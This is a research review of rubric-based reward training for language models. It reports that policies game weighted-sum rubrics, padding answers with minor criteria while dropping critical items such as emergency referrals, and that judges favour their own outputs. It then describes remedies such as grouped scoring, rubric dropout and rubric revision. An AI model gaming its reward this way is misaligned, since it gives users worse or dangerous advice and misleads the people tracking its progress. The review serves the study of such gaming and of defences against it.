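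On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues also calculated how many points each judge added to its own total score, after allowing for its general leniency. The smallest Gemma model added 10.9 points and GPT-5 added 4.6. But the median effect was about half a point, and five of the 12 judges scored themselves lower than their general leniency would predict. The majority vote used as the reference also excluded GPT-5, so some of GPT-5's 4.6 points could be legitimate disagreement. Self-preference was stronger on some topics, including communication and emergency referrals. The most important criterion in the warfarin rubric is about emergency referrals.

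Using several judges from different companies reduced self-preference bias on IFEval but did not remove it. Pombal and colleagues expect this bias to speed up reward hacking, though they ran no training experiments. In GRPO training, the effect may differ from the one they measured, because every answer in a group comes from the same policy and an equal bonus for all of them would cancel out. A judge still does harm if it favours the answers most typical of its own style or overlooks mistakes it would also make.

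### What Moonshot discloses about Kimi K2

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer Moonshot trained K2, a model for public release, partly on the model's own judgments. For tasks such as creative writing, K2 writes several answers and ranks them by using rubrics to compare them in pairs. Moonshot supplies general rubrics for this step, and its data team writes others for particular kinds of instruction, so K2 does not write the rubrics it applies here.

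Moonshot published three general rubrics, on clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity, and two rules against reward hacking: an answer must not open by praising the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good answer. K2 may weigh most of the rubrics against its own preferences, so readers can't tell from the rubrics exactly what training rewarded.

During training, Moonshot keeps updating the judge on K2's attempts at tasks with checkable answers, on the theory that better judgment there will carry over to subjective tasks. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* asserts that this happens and reports strong results for the finished model, including fifth place in a public ranking based on more than 3,000 blind votes. Those results reflect everything Moonshot did to train K2, so they can't show how much the self-judging contributed or whether the judge's skill carried over.

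Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics favour direct answers and penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong". In Qin and colleagues' adversarial tests, an invented figure about ivermectin received full marks under a rubric that penalised hedging. K2 learned from comparisons between its own answers, so its rubrics would favour an answer that left out a real doubt over one that admitted it.

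## Experiments that change the rubric or the scoring to reduce gaming

Roy et al. and Yang et al. repaired loopholes before training, using attacks by another model to guess what a policy might exploit. Other researchers changed the reward itself by combining the verdicts differently, hiding some criteria, revising the rubric as the policy changed, or replacing part of the judge's work with a program.

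### Stopping easy criteria from making up for a missed critical one

In a weighted sum, an answer can miss the most important criterion and make up the points on others. Suppose the rubric for the father on warfarin had no penalty, gave less weight to the emergency department criterion and included two extra minor items. Suppose also that Answer B were longer and met every criterion except the emergency department one.

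| Criterion | Weight | Group | Answer A | Longer Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to go to an emergency department now | 6 | Urgency | met | not met |
| Explains that warfarin raises the risk of bleeding in the skull | 6 | Urgency | met | met |
| Lists warning signs | 3 | Watching him | not met | met |
| Advises against aspirin and ibuprofen | 2 | Watching him | not met | met |
| Suggests noting the time of the fall | 2 | Preparation | not met | met |
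| Suggests making a list of his medicines | 1 | Preparation | not met | met |

With a weighted sum, Answer A gets 12/20, or 0.60, and the dangerous Answer B gets 14/20, or 0.70. If an answer earns a group's points only when it meets every criterion in the group, Answer A still gets 0.60 and Answer B drops to 0.40.

Testing specialists call the first rule compensatory scoring, because strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. The second is conjunctive scoring within each group, much as a learner driver has to pass both a theory test and a road test. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a reward called ProRubric that follows this rule:

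$$R=\frac{\sum_g W_g\prod_{k\in g}q_k}{\sum_g W_g}$$

Here $q_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ (or avoids the fault, if the criterion is a penalty), and $W_g$ is the total weight of group $g$. A model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a paragraph. It ends each paragraph with a clause naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the whole group's credit. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

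The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics, with three runs per reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers on HealthBench's two kinds of criteria. The criteria specific to each conversation mostly measure how much relevant content an answer covers. The consensus criteria measure whether the answer handles the situation appropriately, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

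| Training reward | Conversation-specific criteria | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
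| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised the score on the conversation-specific criteria by 5.5 points but lowered the score on the consensus criteria by 28.1 points. The trained model answered a prompt that said only "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case.

Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points. The overall rating and a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group both recovered slightly more. The benefit therefore seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, rather than from the all-or-nothing rule.

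In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding a criterion that asked whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the user recovered 8.2 points, although the reward was still a weighted sum (fifth row of the table). The paper leaves this criterion out of its method because it closely resembles what the consensus criteria check. Even so, the result suggests that content missing from the rubric explains part of the loss, as Mahmoud and colleagues had proposed, although the paper's abstract says that the criteria are not to blame.

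### Why the formula matters more in training

Qian and colleagues found that changing the weights hardly affected which of two fixed answers scored higher. Changing the weights also had little effect in this training experiment. Grouping is a larger change because it removes the separate reward for each easy criterion.

Gaming is also hard to detect by scoring a fixed set of answers. Those answers weren't written to suit a formula, so the ones that meet many minor criteria will often meet the critical one too, and different formulas rank them similarly. A policy can learn to add whatever raises its reward most easily, and so meet many minor criteria without meeting the critical one.

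This incentive was visible before training. When researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, naming an item from the rubric without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by 1.1. Grouping removed the gain from naming an item, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points, or 2.2 with ProRubric. This is probably because a group that already fails for another reason has no credit left to lose.

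Conjunctive scoring also has drawbacks. When all the criteria formed a single group, the answers within about two-thirds of the sampled sets all got the same reward, which gave GRPO no training signal. Using several groups avoids this, but a high score on one group can then make up for a low score on another. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, against 3,000 for the untrained model. In repeat runs, ProRubric still scored 50.3 on the consensus criteria after 50 steps, when the weighted-sum model had fallen to 35.9. By the end of the runs, ProRubric had fallen to 35.3.

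Training the model to imitate high-scoring answers from RubricHub, without reinforcement learning, did better on the consensus criteria, raising its score from 54.1 to 66.3. This method matched ProRubric on the HealthBench coverage score. But it lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's GPQA-Diamond score by 12 points, while ProRubric raised it by 7.

### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

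Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with an estimate of each answer's quality. They treat answers as students and criteria as test questions:

$$P(v_{ij}=1)=\Phi\big(a_j(z_i-b_j)\big)$$

This is the probability that answer $i$ meets criterion $j$. Here $z_i$ is the answer's quality, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the most probable quality given all the verdicts:

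$$\hat z_i=\arg\max_z\left[\sum_j \log P(v_{ij}\mid z)-\frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, the assumed average, and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed variance of quality.

Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and $a_j$ and $\sigma$ are both 1. An answer that misses only the hardest criterion gets a reward of 0.34, and one that misses only the easiest gets 0.25. A sum with equal weights would give both answers 2/3. Missing the easiest criterion lowers the reward more because, under the model, a good answer rarely misses an easy criterion.

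The method ignores the weights that the developer or generator chose, and it assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which is risky for rubrics that combine separate qualities on purpose. If recommending the emergency department correlates only weakly with meeting the other criteria, the network should learn a low $a_j$ for it. A response that omits the recommendation would then lose little of its score, whatever the criterion's original weight.

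The estimates were more stable than sums in some tests. Yazdani and colleagues split each rubric into random halves and compared how the halves ranked the same answers. Their method raised Kendall's tau between the halves by 0.151 on one science dataset, but only by 0.005 to 0.036 on the other three. In simulations, it was less affected by judge errors concentrated on particular criteria. The plain share of criteria met did slightly better when the judge was lenient towards long answers, an error a policy might exploit.

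For one policy, the share of criteria met after training was 1.7 points higher than with the weighted sum. It was 0.2 points lower for a second policy and 0.1 points higher for a third. Each condition had only one run. The share of criteria met can't show whether gaming fell, because gaming also raises the share that a judge marks as met. Answers were 11% to 48% shorter, depending on the policy, which suggests less padding.

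The same model can select which criteria to judge. When the judge checked only the half of the criteria expected to be most informative about the answers, the policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained ordinarily with the full rubric, and each training step took about a quarter less time.

### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* randomly removes some of the criteria from the reward at each step, because a fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut every time. It scores every answer in a group on the same remaining criteria so that their rewards stay comparable.

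Hiding half the criteria halves the differences between answers on average, and GRPO's scaling undoes this. But it also makes those differences noisier, especially when they depend on only a few criteria. Suppose one answer leads another by six points because of a single criterion worth six. With half the criteria hidden, its lead is six points half the time and zero otherwise, a standard deviation of 3. If the lead comes from six criteria worth one point each, the standard deviation is only about 1.2. Training should therefore respond less steadily to an advantage that depends on one criterion.

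The criterion that dropout hides may be a shortcut, but it may also be the advice to go to an emergency department, in which case an answer that sends the father to hospital gets no credit for doing so. *Rubric Dropout* mentions exempting essential criteria as a possible extension but doesn't test it.

The experiments used RubricHub's medical and science rubrics to train Qwen3 models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded the same test answers. In the medical run without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives averages for steps 400 to 600.

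| Subject | Criteria hidden | Stronger judge's score | Gap between the judges (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 28.2% | 40.3 |
| Medicine | about half | 30.1% | 38.4 |
| Science | none | 50.4% | 37.2 |
| Science | about half | 57.4% | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the science run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, about ten points above the late average with dropout. But finding the peak requires periodic grading by a better judge, or a cheaper warning sign such as the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose.

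Nearly every setting was run only once, so luck could account for some of the differences. The 4-billion-parameter medical model's late average was 23.2% without dropout and 26.2% with half the criteria hidden, but a second run with half the criteria hidden scored 23.1%, which would erase the gain. The larger model's seven-point gain in science is less likely to be chance.

Generated rubrics often repeat themselves, which weakens random dropout. One RubricHub rubric has 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. Several restate the same age range, and one requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each. If three criteria require the same thing, hiding each with a probability of 50% hides all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant that hides similar criteria together scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher in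 all six comparisons. The largest difference again depends on which pair of 4-billion-parameter medical runs one compares, because the variant scored 1.1 points lower in the other pair.

The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. POW3R gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ. It raised the share of criteria met by 0.9 points over the ordinary reward in tests by Yazdani and colleagues. In *Rubric Dropout*, however, the stronger judge scored a POW3R policy 1.2 points below one trained on the ordinary reward. The two studies used different models and slightly different versions of POW3R, so the measure may not be the only cause of the difference.

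### Revising the rubric as the policy changes

Machine-written rubrics can omit criteria, a problem that hiding criteria doesn't solve. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to look for missing criteria throughout training. At each step, the model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new weighted criteria. Some of these discourage excess, such as listing too many details, and could help correct the imbalance towards rewarding added content.

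The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday prompts. The online method here compares the policy with its version from the previous step.

| Training reward | Score on human-written test rubrics | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating, no rubric | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Machine-written rubric | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rubric | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
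| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from comparisons | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

Criteria based on comparing answers raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points over the human-written rubric, but by only 2.4 points after adjustment for length. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a preference for longer answers. On the test rubrics, most of the improvement came from simply adding criteria, since criteria based on single answers did nearly as well.

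The machine-written rubrics did no better than direct ratings on the test rubrics, and did worse than the human-written ones on seven of the study's nine measures. Rezaei and colleagues added new criteria only to human-written rubrics, so it is unclear whether their method would fix a poor machine-written one.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces criteria once all eight answers in a group get full marks on them. GPT-5.4 looks for remaining differences between the answers and writes up to three replacements, and the judge rescores the same answers. For example, eight film scripts all included the elements a user had requested. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script got zero because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

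In four training runs per method, a small Qwen model's scripts averaged 71.98 points out of 100 with fixed rubrics, 73.96 with replacements that described a desirable quality, and 75.80 with replacements that targeted a flaw. GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and scored the test, so the gains may reflect its own bias about what makes a good script. That bias can't explain the preferences of five computer science students, who compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each one. The majority preferred the script from the revised rubrics in 38 pairs and the other script in 13, though the students were not professional scriptwriters.

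Tian and colleagues also graded new scripts on the retired criteria to check whether the policy still met them. At the end of training, 90.4% of scripts still got full marks. Some of the failures may reflect noise in the original grading, since a criterion can get eight full marks partly by luck. This failure rate may be acceptable for scripts, but a similar rate on a safety requirement would be serious.

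### The equating problem

When an exam board replaces one exam with another, a lower average score could mean that the candidates were weaker or that the exam was harder. Testing specialists adjust the scores to make the two exams comparable, which they call equating. To do this, they usually need people who took both exams or questions that appear in both.

A changing rubric creates the same problem. In the runs by Tian and colleagues that targeted flaws, scripts had full marks on the retired criteria but averaged 82% on the replacements. If a revision replaces three of six equally weighted criteria, the average reward falls by 0.09 even though the scripts are the same. The number of criteria and the maximum points stay fixed, which preserves the range of the scale but not its difficulty.

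GRPO's comparisons within a group still work, but a developer can no longer use the reward curve to track progress, as in Mei and colleagues' self-training rounds. A rule that stops training at a set reward level would have the same problem.

Rescoring the same answers with both rubrics, as Tian and colleagues do, measures how much the difficulty changed for those answers. But equating the scores also assumes that both rubrics measure the same construct. A rubric that checks whether an answer includes the requested elements measures a different construct from one that checks whether it explains the clues, so no adjustment can make their scores interchangeable. It is safer to regularly grade answers with a separate rubric that is never revised.

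A fixed rubric makes scores comparable over time but doesn't make them valid. *Rubric Dropout* can log the full-rubric reward at every step because the judge still grades the hidden criteria. For the 8-billion-parameter medical model, that reward averaged about 98% late in training both with and without dropout, and it didn't reflect the decline that the stronger judge detected.

### Giving the judge less to decide

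Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, score answers to questions about images, using programs to check individual criteria wherever possible. For example, if a criterion concerns the time on a clock, a language model extracts the time stated in the answer and a program compares it with the correct time. The language model doesn't see the correct time, so it can't fill it in when the answer leaves it out. A judge handles the criteria that need interpretation, but it doesn't see the image, so it can't work out the solution itself.

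The reward also has a conjunctive part. It falls to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, so optional details can't compensate.

To test the grading, Yu and colleagues constructed 1,000 faulty answers. The table shows how often two kinds received credit they didn't deserve.

| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Undeserved credit, no final answer | Undeserved credit, adversarial answers |
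|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Nothing hidden from the model | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The program helped only on faulty answers, so a developer who measured accuracy only on ordinary answers would have seen no reason to add it. A policy could still exploit many of the remaining errors.

In training, the method averaged 77.7 to 78.2 points across 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for a reward that checked only the final answer. For both methods, Yu and colleagues reported the training checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks, which probably inflated both averages. They didn't compare their reward with an ordinary rubric reward, so the training results don't show how much the program, the hidden information or the rule for essential criteria reduced gaming. The approach helps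 least with open-ended advice, where few criteria have a value that a program can check.

### Who measured the improvement

The measured size of a problem, and of the benefit from a fix, depends on which model grades the final answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used Doubao-mini as the judge during training. When Doubao-lite, a related model, graded the results, training on the weighted sum appeared to gain 17.7 points on the conversation-specific criteria and lose only 8.2 on the consensus criteria. ProRubric beat the weighted sum on the consensus criteria by 6.1 points when Doubao-lite graded the answers and by 10.8 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

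| Remedy | Source | Who or what measured success |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped criteria | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also wrote the groups, with checks by two other models |
| Estimated quality | Yazdani and colleagues | Mainly the share of rubric criteria met |
| Hidden criteria | *Rubric Dropout* | Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from a different company than the training judge |
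| Added criteria | Rezaei and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro on human-written rubrics, and public benchmarks |
| Replaced criteria | Tian and colleagues | GPT-5.4, which also wrote the replacements, then Claude Sonnet 5 and five students |
| Program checks | Yu and colleagues | Benchmarks with known answers, with a model judging the open-ended ones |

A judge from another model family may also be wrong. On HealthBench's set of physician verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement, close to the average physician's 0.65. But it was weakest on the criteria for complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and the physicians 0.57. Without any rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's medical answers to the untrained model's in 67% of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%. No clinicians compared the answers, so it is unclear whether ProRubric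 made the medical advice better or worse.
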